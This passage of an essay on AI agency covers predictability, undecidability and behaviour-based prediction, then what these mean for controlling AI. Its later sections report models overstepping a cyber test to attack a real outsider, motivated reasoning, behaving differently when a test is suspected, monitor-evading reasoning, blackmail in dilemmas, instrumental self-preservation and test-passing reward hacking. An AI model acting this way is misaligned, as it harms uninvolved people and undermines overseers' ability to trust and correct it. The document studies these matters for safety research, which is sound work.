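In each pass, a language model takes in all the text so far and returns a probability for each possible next token. A separate procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and the network runs again. Many current systems write long stretches of reasoning this way before they answer. They may also call tools, such as a program that runs code or searches the web, and the results become part of the text for the next pass.

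In the forum argument, the written token is a bottleneck because it carries only about ten bits. Several commenters replied that a pass can receive far more than this from earlier passes. Through attention, the network can use the activations it computed at every earlier token, so an early decision can influence later passes without appearing in the text.

A chain of computation that stays within the activations is also limited. Each layer can draw only on the layers below it, so the chain can't have more steps than the network has layers. Each token the network writes is fed back in at the first layer, so the chain can continue. A network with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can carry out up to 100,000 layers of computation in sequence. Another commenter pointed out that people also have a small short-term memory and rely heavily on habit, but can still reason by linking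 many thoughts. The argument's author accepted that long reasoning might make the whole picture irrelevant.

Suppose that in one pass, a network working on the maze can only name the squares next to a given square and decide which line to add to its notes. Over many passes through the loop, it could still write down a route, mark a dead end, go back to the junction, try the other branch and compare the lengths of the routes it has found. The run as a whole would be a planner, even though no single pass compares two routes.

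Leela Chess Zero divides the work similarly, with a search program in place of written notes. The network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and the program uses these estimates to explore the positions that follow. Sandmann and colleagues found that with enough search, the full engine recovers puzzle solutions that the network alone drops. The engine and the network use the same weights, but they are different programs with different policies. The Sokoban network falls between these cases, because its loop is inside the network and leaves no written record.

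Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, therefore propose evaluating the whole run, which they write as

τ = (*o*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, *o*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*k*</sub>, *o*<sub>*k*</sub>)

Each *a* is an action, such as a call to the model or to a tool, and each *o* is what comes back. They treat planning as a property of this sequence. They have not yet run the experiment to test for planning, which would insert different kinds of error into the tools' results and check whether the system changes its strategy to suit the error or just repeats the same call.

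If planning can take place across a run, failing to find it in a single pass does not show that the system cannot plan. For example, the Qwen-3 models showed weak backward planning in couplets they wrote without drafting or revising. A model that could draft a line, check the rhyme and revise it would not need to plan the line internally.

Reading a model's written reasoning is not a sufficient test either, because the written steps may not have produced the answer. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. In those cases, the answer was largely settled before the reasoning began. As with activations, the remedy is to change the written plan and see whether the actions change with it.

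Goals can also be in the text given to a network. The same network may repair a program in one run and book a flight in another, depending on the request at the start. In such cases, the internal view implies that the agent is the run and not the network, because only the run contains a representation of that goal. Other aims, like the honesty that training instilled in the ethics experiment, are in the weights and therefore present in every run.

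## How far an agent's behaviour can be predicted

Some writers think an agent is a system whose behaviour can be predicted from its goals, which is the idea behind the intentional stance. Others think nobody can work out in advance what a true agent will do. Chess gives some support to both views, because an observer can predict that a strong player will probably beat a weak one without being able to predict the moves.

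In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky considers a weak player watching Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster. The weak player can't tell what Kasparov's next move will be, and in any position would guess the same move for either player, the one that looks best to them. But they can confidently predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport may not be able to predict any of the turns, but can still predict where the car will end up. The visitor doesn't need to know where the journey starts, but does need to know that the friend wants to get them there, plans well enough and knows the city.

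A reader objected that we can also predict that a pinball will end up at the bottom of the machine, although gravity is not intelligent. Another replied that the probabilities of each bounce are enough to work out where the ball will finish, whereas the probabilities of each chess move are not enough to work out who will win. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov. Suppose you estimate the probability of each move Deep Blue might make, and an imaginary program called RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those probabilities. On every turn you have the same expectations about both programs' next moves, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, you have probably overlooked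 something.

This uncertainty comes from the observer's limits. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says that the designers of a superhuman chess program cannot predict its exact moves "without machine aid". But anyone with a second copy of the program could run it on the same position and see its move. In a game as simple as noughts and crosses, people already know the best play, so no program can surprise them by playing well. Showing that agents are unpredictable in a deeper sense would require a limit that applies to every observer, however powerful.

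### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936, Alan Turing proved a limit on prediction. No program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Running the program is not enough, because if it is still going after a year, it might still stop the next day.

Suppose a checker could always predict correctly whether a program stops on a given input. We could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses the checker to predict whether that program stops when given its own text. Contrary runs forever if the prediction is yes and stops at once if it is no. When we give Contrary its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker is wrong about at least one program.

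In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every question about what a program computes, except those with the same answer for all programs. For example, no method can determine, for every maze program, whether it will ever turn left. If one could, we could test whether any other program *P* stops by writing a maze program that runs *P* first and turns left when *P* has finished. The maze program turns left only if *P* stops, so the method would solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) proves both limits without using a program that examines itself, by deriving them from the fact that no general method can determine whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions.

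Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply Rice's theorem to AI. Given a function that classifies each output as acceptable or unacceptable for its input, no method can determine for every AI system whether its outputs will always be acceptable. This is because a system could contain the method, run it on itself, and produce an unacceptable output if the method classed the system as always acceptable. Alfonseca and colleagues had argued on similar grounds in 2021 that controlling AI is impossible in general. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disagrees that Rice's theorem settles the matter for traits such as being contained or moral. Fox adds that a proof may well be possible for particular kinds of system and particular traits, such as letting people switch the system off.

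### From autonomy to unpredictability

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, makes undecidability a defining feature of agents. A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. The argument runs as follows:

1. A system is autonomous if it has internal states that do not depend only on its current input, if those states help generate its actions, and if it both senses and changes its environment. An autonomous system that can achieve arbitrary goals must be Turing-complete, which means that it can run any program if it has enough time and memory.
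2. The halting problem applies to any Turing-complete system, so at least one question about an autonomous system's future is undecidable.
3. If such a question is undecidable, then from some starting states the system is computationally irreducible. This means that there is no significantly faster way to find out what it will do than to go through every step.
4. Observers therefore cannot predict what an autonomous system will do.

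Autonomy does not imply Turing-completeness. A thermostat with a timer that keeps the boiler off for five minutes after each use has an internal state, the timer, that affects what it does. It also senses and changes the temperature of the room. It therefore meets all three conditions for autonomy, but it cannot run a chess program. Azadi's proof describes how to build an autonomous system that simulates a universal computer, using the environment as its memory. This proves only that some autonomous systems are Turing-complete. Requiring the system to achieve arbitrary goals would exclude the thermostat, but it would also exclude every organism, since none can achieve every goal.

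Turing-completeness does imply undecidability, but this only rules out a single method that works for every starting state over unlimited time. We can still find out whether a particular program will turn left in its first million steps by running it for a million steps. Real computers also have limited memory, so they are not strictly Turing-complete. A machine with *M* bits of memory has 2<sup>*M*</sup> possible states. If it receives no input and is still running after that many steps, it must have repeated a state and will never stop. In principle, we can always find out whether such a machine stops, although with only 1,000 bits this could take about 10<sup>301</sup> steps. Azadi acknowledges that the framework often assumes unlimited resources.

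A question about a system's behaviour can be undecidable even when there is a shortcut for computing its future states. Azadi argues for irreducibility on the grounds that a shortcut would let us check those states one by one and so answer an undecidable question. But ordinary simulation already lets us do this, and it can never establish that a program will run forever. A shortcut would only get us to each state sooner. Suppose a Turing-complete machine pauses after every working step, for twice as long each time. Whether it ever stops is still undecidable, but we can work out its state after a million ticks by computing about 20 working steps, because it spends the rest of the time waiting.

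Another flaw in Azadi's formal definition of irreducibility is that no program that runs for a long time on most inputs can meet it. The definition requires the shortest description of a process's output, given its input, to be about as long as the number of steps the process takes. But the program that runs the process is itself such a description, and its length doesn't grow with the number of steps.

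Even without a shortcut, a system could still be predictable. A faster computer could run the same steps ahead of time, and an observer who only wants to know the outcome may not need the steps at all, as with Kasparov. Undecidability also does not distinguish agents from other systems. Rule 110, a simple procedure that updates each cell in a row to on or off according to its own state and those of its two neighbours, is Turing-complete but pursues no goal. We can also work out everything the maze planner will do in any finite maze, even though it pursues a goal.

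*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) builds on Azadi's argument using active inference, an approach related to Friston's free-energy account. Kapelko's agent balances curiosity, which leads it into unfamiliar situations, against empowerment, its control over what happens next. Curiosity is supposed to make the agent's history "incomputable", meaning that the shortest description of that history grows in proportion to time, but a system that tosses a coin before every move also meets this requirement.

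Kapelko also describes an apparent paradox. A perfect optimiser always does what is best, so it should be predictable, but on Azadi's account a predictable system is not an agent. Kapelko's solution is that predicting an agent requires knowing its entire past experience as well as the rule by which it chooses. Agents would then be hard to predict for lack of data, but someone who had both the rule and the experience could still compute the next action. A simpler solution, suggested by the chess example, is that only someone who can work out the best move can predict a perfect optimiser's moves.

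### Predicting one program

Although no method can predict what every program will do, we can often predict what a particular one will do. Melo and colleagues point out that an ordinary feed-forward network does a fixed amount of computation for each input, so in principle we could test it on every input. In practice there are far too many, since even a picture of ten by ten black or white dots has 2<sup>100</sup> versions, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. An agent that calls a network repeatedly until it decides to stop may never finish, but a limit on the number of calls prevents this.

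Programmers can also write programs in a way that makes proofs about them easier. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) gives the example of Rocq, a language whose restrictions on repetition guarantee that every program stops. Melo and colleagues similarly recommend building AI systems from components with proven properties. They also suggest a filter that replaces any output a judge rejects with an acceptable one. This works for any system that is sure to stop, but Melo and colleagues consider defining the judge the main difficulty.

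Proofs about ordinary software are becoming much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover any input under 64 megabytes, within a model of the processor and operating system. There are more than 2<sup>500,000,000</sup> such inputs, so testing could not establish the same thing. But a crash is much easier to define than most of what we would like to know about an agent.

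Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, is more pessimistic. Considering only finite systems does not yield a general method for checking them, because Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can determine for every logical statement whether it holds in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that we can check a single fixed system, though this may take impossibly long. He argues, however, that the result may no longer hold if the system can rewrite itself. No general method can determine whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change.

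This too is a result about all possible systems and all possible changes. A particular system might accept a new version of itself only if it has a proof that the new version keeps some property, and we could then predict that the property would last. The system would reject some harmless changes because it lacked a proof. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality. They limit how the system can change, but it might still perform a very wide range of tasks.

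### Bounds from observed behaviour

Often an observer has no proof and no copy of the program, only a record of what the agent has done. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how far such a record determines what the agent will do in a new environment. Their assumptions resemble the visitor's about the drive to the airport:

- The observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve, because the record includes its utility.
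- The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to a causal world model. This model only has to match the agent's behaviour, and need not be a separate component.
- The agent is "grounded" in the original environment, meaning that its model gives the correct probabilities for the results of every decision there.

The observer does not know the rest of the model. Two models may agree about the original environment but disagree about the new one. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it is not the best in any model that fits the record, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

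In the main example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Recovery also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which has two levels, 0 and 1. Patients come in five equally common types, but the observer cannot see which type a patient is. The system is about to move to patients who also take a second drug that sets blood pressure to level 1. The table shows which treatments work for each type without the drug, and which would work with it according to two models the system might have.

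| Type | Usual blood pressure | Works without the drug | Works with it, model A | Works with it, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| 2 | 0 | Treatment 1 | Neither | Treatment 0 |
| 3 | 0 | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |

Without the drug, treatment 1 works for 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 40 per cent, so the system chooses treatment 1. With the drug, model A predicts that treatment 1 will work for 80 per cent and treatment 0 for 20 per cent. Model B predicts 40 per cent for treatment 1 and 80 per cent for treatment 0. Both models fit everything the observer has seen, so the observer cannot tell whether the system will switch treatments.

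The models must agree about patients of types 1 and 4, who make up 40 per cent of the population, because the drug does not change their blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half, so they give treatment 1 a lead of 0.2 across the whole population. The observer can't tell from the record how the other 60 per cent will respond to the drug. The lead would be 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 if only treatment 0 worked for them, and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 if only treatment 1 did. Since the lead could be positive or negative, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

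When each decision either succeeds or fails and the observer knows nothing else about the case, the smallest possible lead of decision *d* over decision *d*′ is

min Δ = *P*<sub>*d*</sub>(*z*, success) + *P*<sub>*d*′</sub>(*z*, failure) − 1

Here *z* is the condition that the new environment imposes on everyone, and *P*<sub>*d*</sub>(*z*, success) is the proportion of cases in the original environment that already met the condition and succeeded under *d*. For treatment 1 over treatment 0, the result is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. If the result is above zero, the agent will not choose *d*′. Bellot and colleagues prove that the limit is exact, so when it is below zero, some model that fits the record would make *d*′ the better choice.

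The formula implies that the old environment must resemble the new one quite closely. When the decision does not affect how common the condition is, the result can be positive only if more than half of the observed cases met the condition. In the medical example, treatment 1 worked for all patients with a blood pressure of 1, and treatment 0 worked for half of them. With these success rates, the observer could rule out treatment 0 only if more than two thirds of the observed patients had that blood pressure.

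The bounds also depend on how much the agent knows about the change and how well it meets the other assumptions. The table gives the lowest guaranteed lead for each treatment.

| Situation | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The drug sets everyone's blood pressure to 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but the agent's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same, but the agent has its own measure of recovery, which agrees with at least 90% of recorded recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
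| No drug, but the agent knows that 90% of new patients have a blood pressure of 1 | −0.55 | −1 |
| The agent knows only that something affecting blood pressure has changed | −1 | −1 |

In the last case, no record of past behaviour, however long, could rule out any decision. The same is true if the observer knows nothing about how the agent's goal relates to the recorded utility. This is a serious problem because many goals can fit the same behaviour.

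An agent's behaviour does not reveal all of its beliefs, even in the original environment. By one definition, a decision is fair if the result would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is compatible with a model in which the agent believes its decisions are fair in this sense. An observer therefore cannot infer from behaviour alone that the agent knowingly treats people unfairly.

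These bounds are worst-case limits because they count every model that fits the record, however strange. In both models of the second drug, for example, the drug reverses which treatment works for some patients, which a doctor might consider very unlikely. An observer who can judge which models are plausible may be able to predict well, but without a guarantee. On the other hand, the assumptions make prediction easier than it would be in practice, since real agents do not always choose the best option by their own standards. Bellot and colleagues allow for this by ruling out a decision only if an alternative beats it by some minimum margin.

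### What narrows the bounds

Observing the agent in more environments narrows the bounds, provided that it is grounded in those environments too. Suppose a new hospital differs in both blood pressure and diet, and only 30 per cent of the patients in the record match it on both. The other 70 per cent of cases could have either outcome. If there is also a record of a trial in which a drug set every patient's blood pressure to the new level, and 75 per cent of those patients had the new diet, the share that could have either outcome falls to 25 per cent.

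Knowledge of causes can partly replace such experiments. Suppose patients who already have a blood pressure of 1 respond to treatment just as other patients of the same age would if a drug gave them that blood pressure. The observer can then use the first group's responses to predict the second group's. Bellot and colleagues show that information of this kind narrows the bounds, as long as the agent's own model includes it.

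Knowing how an agent was trained helps an observer judge whether the assumptions hold. Grounding is more plausible if the agent learned by reinforcement in the environment where the observer watched it. The reward is also evidence about the agent's goal, but only to the extent that training distinguished that goal from others. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, an observer who knew that every door in training was red would know that the record could not settle whether the system's goal was doors or red things.

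Access to the agent's internals could help decide between models that fit the same record. If researchers could find out what the medical system predicts treatment 0 will do at a blood pressure of 1, as Bush and colleagues found the Sokoban network's planned route, they might learn, before any patient took the second drug, which treatment the system would choose. Someone with a complete copy of the program can more simply run it on the new inputs, for example to see which of the three maze programs fail to go straight to the exit when the exit moves. If an agent acts over many steps, each action affects what it observes next, so the observer must also simulate the environment. The prediction can be only as accurate as that simulation.

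## What the views imply for controlling advanced AI

The developer of an AI system has a complete copy of the program and can test it, edit it, limit what it can access and switch it off. Which of these measures will work depends partly on what makes the system an agent. Suppose a company trains a model to repair software by rewarding it when the repaired program passes a set of tests. The company wants to know whether the model aims to make the software work or only to pass the tests. Each of the five views suggests a different way to find out.

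### Five approaches to one model

If agency is a useful description, the company should measure how well each goal predicts what the model does. Working software usually passes its tests, so the goal of making the software work and the goal of passing the tests will often predict the same repair. If they predict different repairs in only 2 tasks out of 100, the other 98 provide no evidence about which goal predicts better. A company that relied on an overall score could miss a goal that affects behaviour only in rare conditions.

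On the causal view, a company should change the consequences of a model's actions and see whether the model's policy changes. For example, it could ask the model to fix a program and supply tests that the program can pass while still broken. A model that aims at working software would still repair the program, while one that aims at passing tests might leave it broken. But a model can also do harm out of habit, without adapting to the consequences of its actions. Such a model is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, so a company that looked only for this kind of agency would wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

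On the internal view, the company should find the model's representation of its goal or plan and edit it, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban network's routes. A successful edit could change the model's behaviour in situations nobody had tested. This would fail if the behaviour came from many separate rules, none of which represents the goal. It could also fail if the company edited a real plan that doesn't control what the model does, like the winning moves that the chess network finds and then discards.

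If an agent is a computation, the company should treat all the running copies of the model as making one decision. This affects how it checks their work. Suppose a second model reviews every repair, and each model misses a serious fault 10 per cent of the time. Both will miss a fault 1 per cent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if the reviewer is a copy that makes exactly the same mistakes. The company could also overestimate how much copies agree. Language models usually generate text partly at random, and a copy that has worked on a task for hours has a very different input from one that has just started.

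Those who think agency needs more than computation would look for signs that the system maintains itself, for instance by paying for its own servers. They would see no reason for an ordinary program to resist being switched off, since nothing is at stake for it. That assumption would be dangerous if wrong, because a system can protect itself without a stake in its own survival. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that self-preservation is likely to emerge as a means to almost any goal. For example, a model repairing a program cannot finish the job if someone shuts it down first.

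### Whether intelligence requires agency

Bengio and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by building "Scientist AI", a highly intelligent system that is not an agent. They define agency as the ability to change the world to achieve goals, and argue that understanding the world does not require it.

It has two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer to a question is to be true. The system keeps track of several theories at once and weights each by its probability:

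*P*(answer | question, data) = Σ *P*(answer | question, theory) × *P*(theory | data)

Suppose one theory of a disease has a probability of 0.7 and implies that a drug will work 90 per cent of the time, while a rival theory has a probability of 0.3 and implies that it will work 10 per cent of the time. An AI system should report a 66 per cent chance that the drug will work (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). A system that considered only the more likely theory would report 90 per cent and be overconfident.

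Scientists could use such a system to develop and test hypotheses, and developers could use it as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent took an action, the system would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and the guardrail would block the action if the probability exceeded a limit people had set.

Bengio and colleagues suggest several ways to keep the system from becoming an agent. Its training objective would not depend on its interactions with the real world, so changing the world would not help it meet that objective. The objective would also have a single best solution, and more computing power would make the system more likely to approach it. Users could also ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system does not exist or has no influence.

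The last measure deals with self-fulfilling predictions by having the system forecast what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. Suppose a bank's customers will panic if they read that it is likely to fail. A published forecast of a 20 per cent chance of failure might be correct, but so might one of 99 per cent, because the second would start a panic. The expected squared error of a correct forecast *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.16 for the first forecast and about 0.01 for the second, so a system rewarded for accuracy after publication would do better by causing the panic. Under the measure, only one forecast is correct, and the system cannot improve its score by frightening customers. However, that forecast may be wrong about the real world, where people do read forecasts.

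In the causal view's terms, the system's predictions should not change when the consequences of announcing them change. The system might still count as a limited kind of agent during training, since Kenton and colleagues classify the critic in an actor-critic system as an agent that aims at accuracy. Its safety depends on whether it could become more accurate by influencing the events it predicts.

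One objection is that useful inquiry requires pursuing a goal. A scientist has to decide which experiment to do next, and a computer with limited time has to decide which theories to examine. A system that chooses well is acting to improve its knowledge, and it could improve its knowledge further by acquiring more computers. Bengio and colleagues reply that probabilistic predictions are enough to design experiments. The system could estimate how much each possible experiment would reduce its uncertainty and leave the choice to people. Choosing which theories to examine with a fixed amount of computing power is also much less dangerous than trying to acquire more, and the training objective gives no reward for acquiring more.

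This reply depends on what training actually produces, and a real network will fall short of the single best solution. It may do well in training for reasons that make it fail elsewhere, as in Hubinger and colleagues' red doors example. More computing power might reduce this risk, as Bengio and colleagues expect, but an argument about the best solution does not show how much is enough.

A harder problem is that accurate predictions make it easy to build an agent. A user could ask a predictor which of a thousand messages would most likely persuade a manager to approve a payment, send that message, and then ask what to do next. A short program could automate these steps. The combined system would have a world model, a way of finding plans and a goal, even though the predictor alone had only the world model. The chess engine Leela already combines a network with a search program in a similar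 way.

It seems possible for an AI component to be highly intelligent without being an agent, but difficult to guarantee that everything people build from it will also lack agency. The theorems about world models do not rule out such a component, since they do not prove that a system with an accurate model must pursue any goal.

### Whether language models use their abilities

The systems that companies now sell as agents are mostly language models that receive a goal in their instructions. Everitt and colleagues applied their measure of goal-directedness to eight models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. As a formula, it is

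GD = (*R* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (*R*<sub>c</sub> − *R*<sub>0</sub>)

where *R* is the model's average result, *R*<sub>0</sub> is the result of acting at random, and *R*<sub>c</sub> is the result the model would achieve if it used its abilities fully. In the tower task, blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, so two blocks picked at random have an average total height of 15 centimetres. With five blocks to choose from, the best two average 17.5. If a model measures well enough to reach 17 but its towers average only 16, its score is one half. The score depends on the model's own ability, so a poor measurer can still score 1 by doing its best.

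To estimate *R*<sub>c</sub>, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately and simulated what the model would achieve by combining them. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results but did not close the gap with *R*<sub>c</sub>, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its results worse.

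The models ranked in roughly the same order in all four main tasks, and that order largely matched their willingness to rebuild a tower that kept falling down. A tendency to use one's abilities for an assigned goal therefore looks like a fairly stable property of a model, at least when the tasks all involve blocks. "The model wants to build the tallest tower" was a less reliable description, because it would have led an observer to expect more measurements than the models made. Training may also have given the models other aims, such as finishing quickly. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, their measure covers only the goal in the instructions, so a low score could mean that a model was pursuing a mixture of goals.

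These results fit the view that agency is a useful description that comes in degrees. However, they are weak evidence about current systems, because the tests date from early 2025 and left out models trained to reason at length, which often made up the environment's responses. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* proposes another way to separate ability from goal-directedness. It decodes an agent's beliefs about its surroundings from its activations and judges the agent's actions against those beliefs, so that an error caused by a mistaken belief does not count as a lack of goal-directedness.

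### When judgement and conduct differ

In 2026, a more serious problem was that models went too far in pursuing assigned goals. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to compromise a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The model had described this person as a simulated part of the exercise.

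One explanation is that the model avoids harming people but was mistaken about the facts. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident with simulated tools and no internet access. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers stopped the run just before the harmful step and added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about its situation.

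Once it had about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 replays that included all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

The experiment resembles the outcome-devaluation test for habits. The researchers made it clear that the action would harm a real person, and the model's conduct did not change. Explicitly prohibiting the action had a much larger effect on its conduct. On the causal view, this is evidence that the model was not choosing its actions to avoid harming the maintainer, whatever it answered when asked. "It wants to complete the task" described only its conduct well, while "it wants to avoid harming people" described only its answers.

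The results are harder to reconcile with a simple version of the internal view, on which one representation of what the agent values governs everything it does. This view also separates an agent's world model from the planner that uses it to choose a plan, but Mythos 5 seemed to adjust its beliefs to suit the plan it already had. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. It also argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the person it had chosen to attack must be part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that helped to complete tasks.

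Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including two from OpenAI, often continued the attack in situations where they answered that it would harm a real person. The size of this gap between answers and behavior depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models, all from Anthropic.

The mismatch could be useful for control, because a model that judges an action correctly when asked directly could review what a separate copy is about to do. On the view that an agent is a computation, the two copies need not make the same mistake, because they receive different inputs. But the reviewer would need clear evidence, since Mythos 5 often gave the wrong answer when it had few clarifications. The reviewer might also have to ignore the other copy's reasoning. In a separate incident, Anthropic found that its monitoring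 system would probably have missed the model's behaviour because the reasoning made the behaviour look acceptable.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent. Even the lowest of these rates would mean about three attempts in a thousand similar runs, so a developer should consider all of a model's copies together.

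GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver harmful code. In their written reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because an attack would be harmful or outside the task, and GPT-5.5 mostly because of practical obstacles. If their reasoning is a fair guide, GPT-5.5 might attack when the obstacles are smaller. A measure based only on the models' actions would miss this difference, and the causal view explains why it matters.

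The newer Anthropic models behaved much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected an alignment test more often. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models had become less willing to attack or only less willing during a test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tools' results were made up, and changing the apparent consequences of an action reveals little about a model that does not believe in them.

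### Whether trained character carries over

A developer would rather train a model to behave well everywhere than check its behavior in each situation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of doing this on older Claude models. The test used fictional dilemmas in which an AI could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of extra training.

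| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising people who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last result is the most surprising, because the model was trained only to advise people in conversation but then behaved better when it had to act itself. It also did better on a separate, broader audit than models trained on dilemmas like those in the test. The improvement depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped a final step that revised each response to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19 per cent.

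A view that concerns only patterns of behaviour gives little reason to expect that training a model on advice will change how it acts, since giving advice and taking action are different patterns. The internal view can explain this effect, because training on advice might strengthen a representation of ethical principles that the model also uses when it acts. Researchers have found evidence of such a shared representation in the model that learned to state principles when interrupted. But Mythos 5's actions did not match its answers, so a model does not always use its ethical judgement when it acts.

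Other results link the model's good behaviour to a particular role. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a dilemma had a name other than Claude. After training on documents about the constitution, models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that in unfamiliar situations a model falls back on what it learned about AI from ordinary text, including science fiction. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and such improvements persisted through later reinforcement learning.

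Most of the earlier safety training consisted of conversations without tools, and its effects did not carry over well to tasks in which the model used tools. Adding descriptions of tools to the conversations improved the model's behaviour in the dilemmas, even though it never needed the tools.

Earlier training can even determine what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had learned from beforehand. This fits the theorems on inferring goals, since the same good behaviour is compatible with several goals. A developer therefore cannot predict from the training examples alone how a model will extend them.

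Anthropic's later assessment was less optimistic. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' findings, because some of their training was also narrow. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved more often than later models in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues published their results in May 2026, two months before the incident with Mythos 5, and warned that a score of zero on their dilemmas did not rule out harmful actions elsewhere.

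"Claude avoids harming people" was therefore accurate for a wide range of situations, but not for every role or every long task. It is becoming harder to tell from a model's written reasoning which situations the description covers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes methods that look for misaligned goals directly in a model's activations, as the internal view implies it should.
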